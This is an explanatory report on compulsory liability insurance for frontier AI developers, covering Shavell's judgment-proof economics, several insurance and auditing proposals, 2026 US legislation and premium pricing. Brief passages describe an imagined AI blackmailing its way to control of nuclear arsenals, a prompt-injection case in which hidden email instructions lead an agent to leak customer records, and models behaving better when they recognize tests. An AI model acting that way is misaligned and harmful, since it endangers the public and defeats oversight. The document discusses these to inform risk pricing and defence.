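# Mandatory insurance for harm caused by AI, and how it could be enforced without force

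## What is mandatory insurance for AI harm, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Mandatory insurance for AI harm is a proposed rule that would require a company to hold a minimum amount of insurance before building or releasing a powerful AI system. The insurance would pay the people the system harmed. Governments already apply similar rules to other dangerous activities. Almost every country requires motorists to carry insurance for the injuries they may cause, and international conventions require operators of nuclear plants to hold insurance or some other guarantee that they can pay. In 2020 the European Parliament called for the same duty on operators of high-risk AI systems. *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance* (Faure and Li, 2022) criticizes that call as too loose and argues that the case for making insurance mandatory depends on whether the harm could be serious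 enough to bankrupt the company that has to pay for it.

### Liability and insurance in plain words

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has done to somebody else. Its two main forms are negligence, where a person pays only if they took too little care, and strict liability, where they pay even if they were careful. In *Foom Liability*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson explains that courts use negligence for familiar activities such as driving, where people can tell what proper care looks like, and strict liability for things like dynamite and pet tigers. He would also apply strict liability to AI that improves itself at great speed ("foom"). Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, also wants strict liability for AI, partly because a developer can satisfy a negligence standard by following established safety practice,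 and no established practice yet makes the most capable systems safe.

Limited liability is a separate idea, despite the name. It means that a company's shareholders can lose only what they invested. If the company owes more than it owns, it goes bankrupt, but the shareholders keep their houses and savings.

Liability cover is insurance against having to pay other people for harm. Faure and Li give the example of a restaurant whose robot waiter topples over. Liability cover would pay for a guest's burns but not for the owner's ruined carpet. The price of the policy is called the premium, and the most the insurer will pay is called the limit. In its simplest form, the premium equals the probability of the harm multiplied by its size, so covering a 1% chance of a $1 million claim costs $10,000. In practice, insurers charge more to cover their expenses, and more again when they know little about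 the risk. They also worry about moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care once someone else will pay for the loss.

In rough outline, an AI developer would need an insurer willing to cover harm to outsiders up to some large sum. Because the insurer's own money would be at stake, it would examine the developer's systems and safety work, charge more where the danger was greater, and require precautions as a condition of cover. A developer that could neither find affordable cover nor show enough money of its own could not go ahead. Weil would require more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities, while other writers would set the requirement differently. Human extinction would leave nobody to file a claim, so some want payment for that risk in advance.

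### The judgment-proof problem

The economic argument for mandatory insurance comes mainly from Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines people and firms that cannot pay in full the damages a court orders, whom lawyers call judgment-proof. Someone with $30,000 who may cause $100,000 of harm will treat the accident as if it did $30,000 of harm, because a court can take no more than that.

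Let *x* be what a person spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident given that spending, *h* the harm and *y* the person's assets. The best *x* for society minimises *x + p(x)h*. Because the person can never pay more than *y*, they minimise *x + p(x)y* instead whenever *y* is less than *h*. It is worth spending on care until the last dollar removes only a dollar of expected harm, but the person stops earlier because somebody else would bear part of the harm that the next dollar would prevent.

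If a firm worth $50 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $10 billion. The firm can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected loss is $0.5 billion, or 5% of the expected harm, and the victims bear the other 95%.

Shavell identifies two bad decisions that can result. First, a firm may take up an activity that does more harm than good. If it expects to earn $3 billion from a project with this risk, it will go ahead because it expects to pay only $0.5 billion for the harm, even though the expected harm is more than three times the gain. Second, a firm may take too little care. A $1 billion safety programme that halved the risk would prevent $5 billion of expected harm but save the firm only $0.25 billion, so a firm that looked only at money would turn it down.

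Shavell found that the second problem is smaller under negligence than under strict liability, because a firm that takes proper care escapes liability instead of only making it less likely. Suppose the same halving of the risk cost $0.4 billion, and a court would consider a firm that skipped it careless. Under strict liability the firm would still decline, since it would save only $0.25 billion. Under negligence it would pay the $0.4 billion to eliminate an expected liability of $0.5 billion. If the precaution cost more than $0.5 billion, the firm would decline under either rule. Negligence also leaves a careful firm paying nothing for the harm that remains, so the firm has no reason to consider whether the activity is worth the danger.

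But limited assets also make care slightly cheaper, because a firm that goes bankrupt would have lost the money it spent on safety anyway. At a 1% risk, this discount is about a cent on the dollar, which does little to close a gap of 95%.

In the example, limited liability caps what can be recovered at $50 billion, even though the shareholders may together own far more. Economists therefore call it a subsidy to risk, worth $9.5 billion here and larger when the possible disaster is larger. In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), Hansmann and Kraakman argued that firms were already organizing themselves to take advantage of this subsidy. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, Shell announced plans to have independent contractors carry its crude oil. Between 1967 and 1980, the formation of small firms sped up noticeably in hazardous industries compared with industry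 at large, though the study that found this did not separate independent firms from subsidiaries of big ones. The usual defence of limited liability is that companies could not raise capital efficiently without it. Hansmann and Kraakman doubted this where the creditors are accident victims, who never agreed to lend the company anything. They proposed making shareholders pay in proportion to their holdings, which they thought better than mandatory insurance.

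An October 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, makes the same complaint about the AI industry. It describes limited liability as a privilege that the state grants on the understanding that someone insures, regulates or otherwise makes good the harms a firm can do, and argues that this understanding does not hold for frontier AI in the United States.

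### How judgment-proof are AI companies?

Small AI companies often cannot pay for the harm they cause. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) treats early-stage firms that sell AI-generated legal advice as a classic case, because their potential liability far exceeds their assets. Many of these firms also limit their liability in their terms of service. Their customers came to them because they could not afford a lawyer, so they are unlikely to sue over bad advice.

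Anthropic, one of the largest developers, sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a price that valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). That is more than the harm in the example. But market value depends on expected profits, and a company whose product had just done a trillion dollars of damage could expect few. Victims could probably collect something closer to the $107.3 billion the company was raising in its public and private share sales combined.

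In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examined which AI developers could pay a $20 billion liability, about the most that insurers could feasibly cover for one company. On that year's figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, but several start-ups could not. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but concludes that the judgment-proof problem is not the main reason big developers take too little care. Trout guesses that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash at all times. Shavell's model includes only what a firm owns today, while the people who run these companies also care about future profits. Trout thinks the race for market share and founders' overconfidence distort their choices more than the judgment-proof problem does.

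That objection is a good one for harms in the tens of billions of dollars, but it weakens as the harm grows. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that insurers who specialise in AI put the biggest companies' potential liabilities in the tens and perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars, and that a major incident could overwhelm even their finances. If the harm reached a trillion dollars or more, almost no developer could pay the damages in full, though one whose owners have a trillion dollars of share value to lose has more reason to be careful than the $50 billion firm.

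### How insurance pools a risk

Insurance lets people take risks that none of them could afford alone. Suppose a hundred equally rich people each have a 1% risk of doing harm worth ten times what they own. If each puts a tenth of their wealth into a common fund, the fund holds ten times one person's wealth. That is enough to pay in full for one accident, which is the number the group should expect on average.

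Premiums that cover only the one accident expected on average can fall short. The chance of no accident is about 37%, and the chance of exactly one is about the same, which leaves a 26% chance of two or more. The fund would then run out of money before every victim was compensated, so the pool needs capital as well as premiums. If it could pay for three accidents, the chance of a shortfall would drop to about 2%, but the extra reserve would have to be twice the total premiums. Insurers raise this capital from investors, who want a return on it, which is one reason premiums exceed the expected loss.

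A larger pool can guard against a shortfall much more cheaply. With 10,000 members instead of a hundred, the fund should expect 100 accidents. If each member paid 12% of their wealth instead of 10%, it could pay for 120, and the chance of a shortfall would again be about 2%. In the pool of a hundred, the same extra payment would hardly help, because it covers only a fifth of a second accident. Statisticians call this the law of large numbers, and Faure and Li stress that insurers depend on it. It also requires accidents to be independent of one another. If one fault in a widely used AI model set off many claims at once, which insurers call correlated losses, having more members would not help. Frontier developers are also few, so a pool of them would be small.

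### Why the cover would have to be compulsory

The hundred people would have little financial reason to join the pool voluntarily. Alone, each can lose at most everything they own, so a 1% risk means an expected loss of 1% of their wealth. Joining the pool costs them 10%, and nine-tenths of that pays for harm that would otherwise have fallen on the victims. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends seven-tenths of the premium on such harm. For the $50 billion AI firm, the share is at least 95%, because full cover would cost at least $10 billion and the firm's own expected loss is $0.5 billion.

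Some people would buy insurance anyway because they are risk-averse. Shavell showed that such people buy full cover if their assets are above a certain level and none if they are below it. Those who care only about the average outcome never buy cover for a harm larger than their assets. Big companies tend to fall into this second group because their shareholders can spread their money over many firms. Trout fully accepts this part of the theory, arguing that a judgment-proof company has no interest in insuring against liabilities to which it is in effect immune, so somebody has to require it to insure.

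George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Hindustan Times that the biggest AI companies are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover but that nobody sells it on that scale. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the claim fits the theory well enough. A company with hundreds of billions of dollars has every reason to insure a loss of five billion, which it would otherwise pay itself. It has no reason to insure the part of a disaster that it could not pay for. A mandate limited to what insurers can sell would not cover much of that part either. Adding $20 billion of cover to the $50 billion firm would raise its share of the expected harm from 5% to 7%.

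Mandatory insurance can also weaken the incentive to take care. Shavell imagines an electric utility worth $200 million that has to take out a $1 billion policy on its nuclear plant. If the insurer cannot tell how often the utility inspects the plant or how well it trains the staff, the premium will be the same either way, and the utility may skimp on both. Without insurance, it would at least have its own $200 million at stake. In a later paper, *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) adds that the premium itself weakens the incentive, because a person with $200,000 who pays $30,000 for a policy has only $170,000 left to lose.

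Insurance instead gives people more reason to be careful when the insurer can see what they are doing. For someone with $100,000 who runs a 1% risk of doing $1 million of harm, cutting that risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves $100 if they are uninsured. With $500,000 of cover and a premium that follows the risk, it saves $500. Much of the dispute over AI insurance is therefore about whether an outsider can judge how careful a developer is.

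Shavell also compared compulsory insurance with a simpler rule, that a firm must own some minimum amount of assets before it may operate. A minimum does not weaken anyone's incentive to be careful, but it shuts out firms that could easily pay for the harm they will cause on average. For example, a chemical plant might have expected losses of $100,000 and a worst case in the millions. A $2 million minimum would bar an owner who could pay the $100,000 but had less than $2 million. Where insurers can observe how careful firms are, the best insurance requirement is better than the best minimum. Where they cannot, either may be better. The case for requiring insurance looks strongest for firms that endanger bystanders, because bystanders, unlike customers, cannot respond to the danger by refusing the product or paying less for it.

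Faure and Li worry that if the law accepts only insurance, insurers will in effect license AI, because a system that nobody will cover cannot operate. They would also let developers use bank guarantees, bonds or shared funds. Weil sees insurers' power to stop a system as a merit. Who is right depends on whether insurers refuse cover because the system is dangerous or only because they have no past claims from which to work out a price.

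A company gains by staying uninsured, so the rule also needs an enforcer that can penalize companies that do. In most proposals the enforcer is the state, which can refuse a licence or impose a fine. Fewer writers would leave enforcement to trading partners, who could ask for proof of cover in their contracts and decline to deal with a developer that had none.

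## Who would have to be insured, against what, and for how much?

A law requiring AI developers to carry insurance must specify, in terms courts can apply, who buys cover, what sort of accident makes the insurer pay (the trigger), whether victims have to prove carelessness, how much cover is enough, and who examines the developer. The European Parliament answered these questions in 2020, and three individual writers have since answered them differently. The sums they mention range from €1 million to about $200 billion.

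### Four designs

The European Parliament's resolution of October 2020 asked the European Commission to propose a regulation on liability for AI, and included a draft text. Under the draft, operators, the businesses that run an AI system or keep it running, would be strictly liable for harm caused by systems on a list of high-risk uses. They would also need enough insurance to cover the maximum compensation, which was €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage, however many people one accident hurt. Those amounts would be enough if a warehouse robot crushed someone's leg, but would cover only a small part of the harm from a cyberattack on a hospital network.

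The Commission did not take up the idea. In 2022 it proposed a milder directive, which would have helped victims prove negligence and left compulsory insurance to a later review. It dropped the directive in 2025. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that the EU now relies mostly on regulators, who have begun to enforce its AI Act and can fine companies that break it.

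In 2023, the blogger Peter McCluskey proposed a much larger requirement in response to Hanson's suggestion of strict liability for AI that rapidly improves itself. McCluskey wanted the world's most ambitious AI labs to hold insurance against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage, or prove that they could pay that much themselves. To arrive at the figure, he imagined an AI that hacks and blackmails its way into apparent control of several nuclear arsenals before people shut it down, with no clear harm to innocent people. He guessed that the right penalty would be about $10 billion, give or take a factor of ten.

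McCluskey thought this would supply perhaps a tenth of the ideal incentive, since AI could do more damage than any company can pay for. He worried mainly about overconfident labs, not ones that would knowingly run a 5% risk of killing everyone. Overconfident labs would dismiss talk of extinction but still respond to the price of insuring against a smaller accident. If an insurer saw a 5% chance of a lab's system starting a minor war, it would charge for that risk, and the lab would have to deal with the bill whatever it believed about extinction.

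*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a scheme modeled on the nuclear industry's. Developers of frontier models would have to insure against "Critical AI Occurrences", which are events that caused, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Trout leaves the exact definition open. A law might define these events by the size of the damage, the technical failure that caused them, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or what they damaged (such as critical infrastructure).

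Liability under Trout's plan would be strict, exclusive and limited. "Exclusive" means that victims could sue only the developer, not the cloud company that hosted the model or the business that used it. This reduces litigation and lets insurers offer more cover. If victims could sue all three companies, one accident might lead to claims on three policies, and an insurer that had sold all three would need to hold money against each. With a single defendant, it could put all of that money behind one policy.

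"Limited" means that the law would cap what the developer could owe. Bankruptcy already caps what victims can collect, so if the legal cap is well above what the developer owns, and the developer must insure up to it, victims get more than they would with no cap and no insurance. With neither, the $50 billion firm that might do $1 trillion of harm would pay only 5% of it. With a $200 billion cap and insurance to match, the firm and its insurer would together pay 20%. Trout gives $200 billion only as an example, and suspects that a much higher cap would make developers do less without making them more careful. Trout estimated in 2025 that insurers could feasibly cover one company for only about $20 billion, so governments would have to cover most of the rest.

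Trout also gives a reason for insurance that does not depend on bankruptcy. The developers that get furthest ahead are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger, because they spend less time and money on avoiding it. Economists call this a winner's curse. A premium makes an overconfident developer pay a definite cost now, in place of an uncertain later cost that it doesn't expect to face.

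The most recent design, in Weil's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), would have policies cover a developer's whole operation for a year at a time, instead of covering particular models. The government would set the minimum cover for different circumstances, though Weil does not suggest a figure. An insurer would do the work that other proposals give to a safety auditor.

| Design | Who must insure | What makes the insurer pay | Kind of liability | Amount | Who examines the insured |
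|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament, 2020 | Operators of high-risk AI systems | Harm from a listed system | Strict, capped | €1–2 million | An ordinary insurer |
| McCluskey, 2023 | The most ambitious labs worldwide | Accidents resembling a rapid AI takeover | Strict | $10–100 billion | An insurer, unless the lab proves it can pay |
| Trout, 2024 | Frontier developers | Critical AI Occurrences | Strict, exclusive, capped | Up to the cap, perhaps $200 billion | Insurers acting as a pool |
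| Weil, 2026 | Frontier developers | Harm for which the developer is liable | Strict, with no immunity | A minimum set by government | A competing insurer or an evaluator it hires |

### Insurers or paid auditors?

American lawmakers have mostly followed another idea, in which the government sets safety goals and licenses private bodies, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to check whether developers meet them. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports this approach, traces it to 2023, when the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed "regulatory markets" in which licensed private regulators would compete. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued for a version he calls private governance, which he compares to bank supervision. The nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation. These proposals all start from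 the fact that governments understand frontier AI less well than the labs do, and that rules written into law go out of date.

The main federal bill to use IVOs is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. It would require the biggest developers to hire an IVO to assess their safety work continuously.

Weil agrees that private experts should do the checking but objects to who pays them. Under these schemes, the developer would typically choose the IVO and pay its fees. An IVO that wants repeat business would have a reason to be lenient, and a developer could shop around for a lenient one, so competition between IVOs would lower standards. Weil compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that issued securities picked their own rating agency, which put the agencies under pressure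 to give good ratings.

The problem gets worse if a passing grade also protects the developer from lawsuits. A developer that is liable for harm has a reason to take any precaution that prevents harm cheaply, but one protected by a certificate has a reason to do only what earns the certificate. The government could license the IVOs and revoke the licenses of lax ones, but to do that well it would need the expertise it hoped to get from them.

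An insurer, by contrast, loses money on claims if it charges too little and loses customers if it charges too much. Its money is at risk for as long as the policy runs, so it has a reason to keep watching the developer and to make fixing problems a condition of renewal. It could employ the same specialists as an IVO or hire the IVO, which would then be working for a client that loses money when the assessment is wrong.

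Supporters of IVOs often point to Underwriters Laboratories, an American firm. Manufacturers pay for its tests, yet people trust its UL mark, which appears on billions of products. Weil replies that fire insurers backed the laboratory when it began in 1894, because they paid when faulty wiring burned down a building. Manufacturer fees work today because the person who buys a toaster is usually the person it might burn, and so wants the mark. Frontier AI mostly endangers people who are not its customers, so Weil prefers the example of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. American car insurers fund it to rate cars on, among other things, how well they avoid pedestrians, since the insurers pay when a car hits somebody.

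Weil also argues that insurance can keep up with changes in AI, because commercial policies already run for one year and adjust to what the customer does. For example, insurers price cover for workplace injuries on an estimated payroll and correct the price at the end of the year. A new frontier training run, or a capability that nobody had evaluated, would trigger a new assessment of the developer, but routine updates would not. An industry that raises tens of billions of dollars for computing can afford premiums in proportion to the danger. Weil thinks the system is working if a company cannot afford the premium on what it wants to do.

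Defenders of IVOs have a partial reply. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, wants competing verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes, and a government that can revoke a verifier's licence if its work proves unreliable. The Foundation for American Innovation adds that each verifier would build a track record. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is stricter about conflicts of interest than Weil's comparison with rating agencies might suggest. An IVO must demonstrate its independence from the AI industry to get a licence, and it must report where its money comes from. The government must revoke the licence if models that the IVO verified turn out to have inadequate protection, unless the IVO had identified the problem, recommended an adequate fix and been ignored.

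The clear advantage of revocation over insurance is that it can happen before anybody gets hurt, whereas an insurer loses money from its mistake only when a claim arrives. But revocation depends on an official noticing that the IVO's work was bad, and the developer would still choose and pay the IVO. The IVO's track record on catastrophes will not help much either, because it will consist almost entirely of years in which nothing happened, and a careless IVO can have the same record as a careful one for a long time. Insurers have this problem too, because a careless insurer also collects premiums until the disaster.

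Weil accepts that the argument fails for the largest disasters. An insurer that can pay out at most $20 billion loses the same amount in a $2 trillion accident as in a $20 billion one, so it has no more at stake in the damage above $20 billion than a paid auditor does. Weil would therefore make insurers disclose their assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep some public oversight of extreme risks. This limit matters for the FRONTIER Act, which is about catastrophic risk, defined as starting at 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. Insurers would be better judges than paid auditors of accidents between that threshold and about $20 billion. For larger accidents, they would help only to the extent that precautions against smaller accidents also prevent larger ones. Weil expects that they often would, since better containment and monitoring reduce the risk of both.

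The claim that the government would need no AI expertise is harder to accept. Under Weil's proposal, the government only has to set the minimum cover and check that insurers can pay. But the minimum would differ between developers, and in 2024 Weil wanted it to rise with how dangerous a model's capabilities are. Somebody has to judge that danger, and the developer's insurer is not neutral, because it would need more capital if the capabilities were judged very dangerous.

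Weil and Trout also disagree about competition. Weil expects insurers to compete to price the risk accurately. Trout expects the sums to be so large that insurers will have to pool their money, and thinks this is an advantage. Competing insurers are reluctant to pay for safety research that their rivals can use for free, and they do not want to annoy customers with strict advice. A single pool selling compulsory cover would have neither problem. The pool could overcharge, so Trout suggests regulating its prices or letting developers set up a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers.

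### The hard parts to draft

Whether a law covers an AI company usually depends on how many calculations the company used to train its models. The FRONTIER Act applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later fine-tuning. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), an advocacy group's model bill that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes, uses the same threshold. Counting calculations is much easier than measuring danger, but the number needed for a given level of ability falls as training methods improve. The FRONTIER Act requires officials to consider this when they review the threshold, but lets them only raise it. A future model that was as dangerous as today's but took fewer calculations to train could fall outside the law, and officials could not lower the threshold to cover it.

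McCluskey expected clever start-ups to find ways around any definition of the AI that must be insured, just as Uber and Airbnb competed with taxis and hotels without meeting the legal definition of either.

Lawmakers often add a second threshold based on money. The FRONTIER Act requires an IVO only for developers that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Weil suggests amending the bill to link verification to insurance. If Congress required only the same developers to carry insurance, a lab that had spent $20 billion on training but not yet sold anything would be exempt, even though companies with no income are the least likely to be able to pay for an accident.

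The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone can then download and change the model, and the developer cannot take it back. Axios asks who should pay when a business builds an agent on an open model in the cloud and the agent harms another company. Under Trout's exclusive liability, the developer would pay, at least if the harm was catastrophic. The Future of Life Institute would also hold the developer responsible for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm caused by any version of the model within five years of release, and would exempt the downstream businesses and cloud companies.

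That rule would fit badly with Weil's annual policies. Weil would have the insurer reassess a developer that releases weights, but the insurer could agree to the release and then refuse to renew the policy a year later. The developer would still have four years of liability and no cover, and ordering it to stop would achieve little because the model would already be on other people's computers. A workable rule would probably have to make the developer buy all five years of cover before the release.

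Requiring cover could also leave the industry to a few rich companies. McCluskey pointed out that if the required amount were much more than $10 billion, only the wealthiest organizations could afford to work on the most advanced AI, and he was not sure they would be the most responsible. Trout worries less about this because scholars expect the industry to concentrate anyway.

The rich companies may not need an insurer. Most insurance mandates let a company self-insure by proving that it could pay claims itself, and the biggest AI companies could do so even for Trout's $20 billion. Self-insurance is fine if the mandate is meant to ensure that victims get paid. It defeats the purpose of Weil's plan, though, because no outsider with money at stake would be examining the companies with some of the most powerful models. Trout's mutual might be a reasonable compromise, since a developer that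 insures its rivals has a reason to ask what they are doing.

The insurer may also fail to pay. McCluskey feared that some countries would allow fly-by-night insurers to sell policies that would never pay for much. Weil would have the government check that insurers are solvent, which works for insurers it supervises but doesn't address a lab that trains its models abroad. McCluskey therefore thought the dangers that worried him most would need an international agreement on liability and insurance, which would be harder to make work than an agreement on a ban.

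Alternatively, investors could put up the money in advance. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests regulators could require a minimum amount of catastrophe bonds before licensing a frontier developer. Investors place money in a separate fund, which holds it in safe assets, and the developer pays them a regular fee. If a defined catastrophe happens, the investors lose the money. Because the money is already set aside, payment doesn't depend on an insurer's promise, though someone still has to define which events count as a catastrophe.

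### McCluskey's odds

McCluskey guessed what would happen if countries agreed on strict liability for the kind of accidents Hanson had in mind. The most likely result, at 55%, was a "leaky ban", in which labs would postpone their riskiest training runs and some start-ups would find ways around the definition. Safety researchers would gain one to five years, but the first extremely capable AI would be more likely to come from somebody reckless. McCluskey could not tell whether the world would be safer on balance.

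He gave a 20% chance that the requirement would do nothing, either because AI was so profitable that companies would pay the premiums or because the law let them insure themselves. He gave a 10% chance to an oligopoly, in which a handful of companies bought insurance for about $10 billion each and the insurers learned too little to give useful safety advice. This would make things slightly safer by keeping out a few reckless companies. He gave a 5% chance that insurers would refuse to write policies, damages would gradually rise, and research would stop for good.

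McCluskey also gave a 10% chance to the outcome he hoped for, in which insurers at first ask for more than $10 billion to cover even the most reputable labs. A year later one insurer sells a policy for $5 billion, and six months after that several sell for $3 billion. The labs use the delay of a year or two for safety research. Overall, McCluskey gave the proposal a 5% chance of an important safety benefit, which he considered a lot in the circumstances. That is lower than 10%, presumably because the other odds assume that countries have already reached an agreement.

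These are one person's guesses from 2023, when a $10 billion premium would have stopped most AI labs. Anthropic was raising more than ten times that amount in late 2026, so the chance that companies would pay the premium and carry on is probably higher than 20% now.

### The law in December 2026

No American law or bill appears to require frontier developers to carry insurance. Legislators have focused on audits and the right to sue.

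The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit and report serious incidents, but not to carry insurance, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. The Commerce Department could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer that defied the order could owe up to $10 million per violation per day. Trahan is now reworking the bill, possibly without Obernolte, and Democrats have won majorities in both houses of the next Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

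Anthropic gave a few congressional offices a rival draft in October. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess frontier models, and the department could ask a court to block a model that created a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and that Anthropic promised to reconsider the thresholds. Published accounts of the draft mention no duty to insure. Labs could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the verdict, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. This condition would rule out an outright bribe, but evaluators would still want the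 lab to hire them again the next year, which was Weil's complaint.

Other members of Congress want to make developers easier to sue. In October, Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would help third parties sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill that would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew or should have known that their agents could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. Hawley expects this to give companies "every incentive" to keep their products safe (MeriTalk, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*). The financial incentive is limited to the value of what a company owns, though the threat of prison adds to it. The Future of Life Institute's model bill goes further, with strict liability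 for catastrophes, but its summary includes no insurance requirement either, although it describes the harm as too big for any insurer to absorb.

California enacted its own verification law, SB 813, on 9 September 2026. Weil's July essay treated the bill as dead and described a version that would have let developers earn a shield from lawsuits by meeting the standards of a private body accredited by the state attorney general. The law as signed puts verifiers under the state's Government Operations Agency instead. The office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary, so the law cannot require anyone to buy insurance. Governor Gavin Newsom has since ordered the agency to move faster and to consider placing auditors inside the labs, according to Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026).

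Connecticut's 2026 AI law sets up a pilot programme in which the state may approve up to five IVOs. According to Weil, their certificates would help a company in court but not protect it completely.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, which OpenAI supports, would protect developers from lawsuits over harms such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, so long as they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published their safety reports (Tech Newsday, *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*, 2026). The bill was still in a Senate committee in April. This protection would undermine any later insurance mandate, because liability insurance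 pays only what the insured company legally owes.

A state could still try its own insurance mandate. The original FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in transparency, auditing and verification, or incident reporting. Insurance is not one of those subjects, but a developer might argue that Weil's scheme counts as verification because the insurer does the verifying. Trahan's November revision would weaken that argument because, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), it would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one.

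## How would an insurer price a developer's risk and change its conduct?

No law yet requires frontier developers to buy insurance, so nobody has observed an insurer covering one for a full policy year. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for insuring AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), and the other authors include people at insurers, brokers, universities, OpenAI and Anthropic.

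The plan has eight parts. Three would serve the whole market: a shared record of accidents, research into failures that hit many customers at once, and technical standards. The other five are the stages of a policy, from writing the contract, choosing customers, and setting the price to monitoring and handling accidents and claims. The plan is mainly for businesses that build on other companies' models, because there are enough of them to share the risk. A frontier developer would go through much the same stages, but would have few others to share the risk with and far more at stake.

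### The application and the tests

An insurer starts by asking questions about the developer and its models. For a frontier developer, Weil would look at how much computing power went into its models, how they performed in tests of ability and safety, and how widely people use them. Trout and colleagues would also ask how much a system does without human approval, who in the company is in charge of risk, and what that person has the power to do. They expect the last two questions to be among the most useful.

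For example, an insurer might ask whether staff can explain the "rule of two", under which an AI agent should have at most two of three permissions: to read material from strangers, to see private data, and to send messages or make changes. An agent with all three could open an email containing hidden instructions and obey them by sending out customer records. Removing any one permission prevents this.

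Applicants often fill in such forms wrongly, by mistake or on purpose, so the insurer would also test the systems. It could compare models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions. Performance evaluations measure how often a system fails at the work it will actually do. In red-teaming, testers try to make the system misbehave, for instance by persuading it to break its safety rules, to see how bad a failure could get. Where several agents work together, testers can corrupt one and see whether the others catch the mistake.

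Tests can reveal differences between developers' models that don't show up on an application form. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted books from several developers' models, which were about equally capable, the results varied widely. Trout and colleagues attribute the gap to safeguards.

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, argues that insurers can get data on AI more easily than they once could on nuclear power, because stress-testing a live AI system is cheap and stress-testing a live reactor is impossible. This is a fair point about a finished model, but it applies less to a developer's security against theft, which depends on staff and habits as well as software. Tests would also mislead the insurer if a model behaved better when it recognized them, and the access a developer grants limits what testers can learn.

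### What a $10 billion policy would cost

The premium has three main parts:

*premium = expected loss + cost of capital + expenses*

The expected loss is what the insurer pays out in an average year, and the cost of capital is the return investors want on its reserves. Expenses include staff, testing and lawyers.

Suppose a developer buys $10 billion of cover. Each year there is a 0.5% chance of an accident that uses up the whole limit and a 5% chance of a smaller, $500 million accident. The expected loss is $75 million a year, with $50 million from the large accident and $25 million from the smaller one. If the insurer has to hold the full $10 billion, and investors want 8% a year on top of what the money earns in safe assets, capital costs $800 million. Another $25 million for testing and staff brings the premium to $900 million, or 9% of the limit.

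So being able to pay claims costs the insurer more than ten times as much as the average claims themselves. Trout writes in his 2025 paper that insurers usually aim to pay out 40% to 60% of premiums in claims. In this example, the insurer would pay out about 8%.

These numbers are illustrative, but the price is close to a real estimate. After talking to insurers, Trout guessed that a few might sell a frontier developer a few hundred million dollars of cover for catastrophic risks, at 6% to 10% of the limit. A typical cyber policy costs 0.05% to 0.5% of its limit, and a technology company's cover for professional mistakes costs 0.3% to 3%. Trout doubted that insurers would willingly sell much more than $500 million of catastrophic cover.

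If the developer halves the chance of the large accident, the expected loss falls by $25 million and the premium falls from $900 million to $875 million, a drop of less than 3%.

Whether the $25 million saving on the premium is enough of a reward depends on how much harm the accident would do. If it would do $10 billion, the developer has prevented $25 million of expected harm, so the saving is the right size. If it would do $1 trillion, the developer has prevented $2.5 billion of expected harm, and the saving is only 1% of that.

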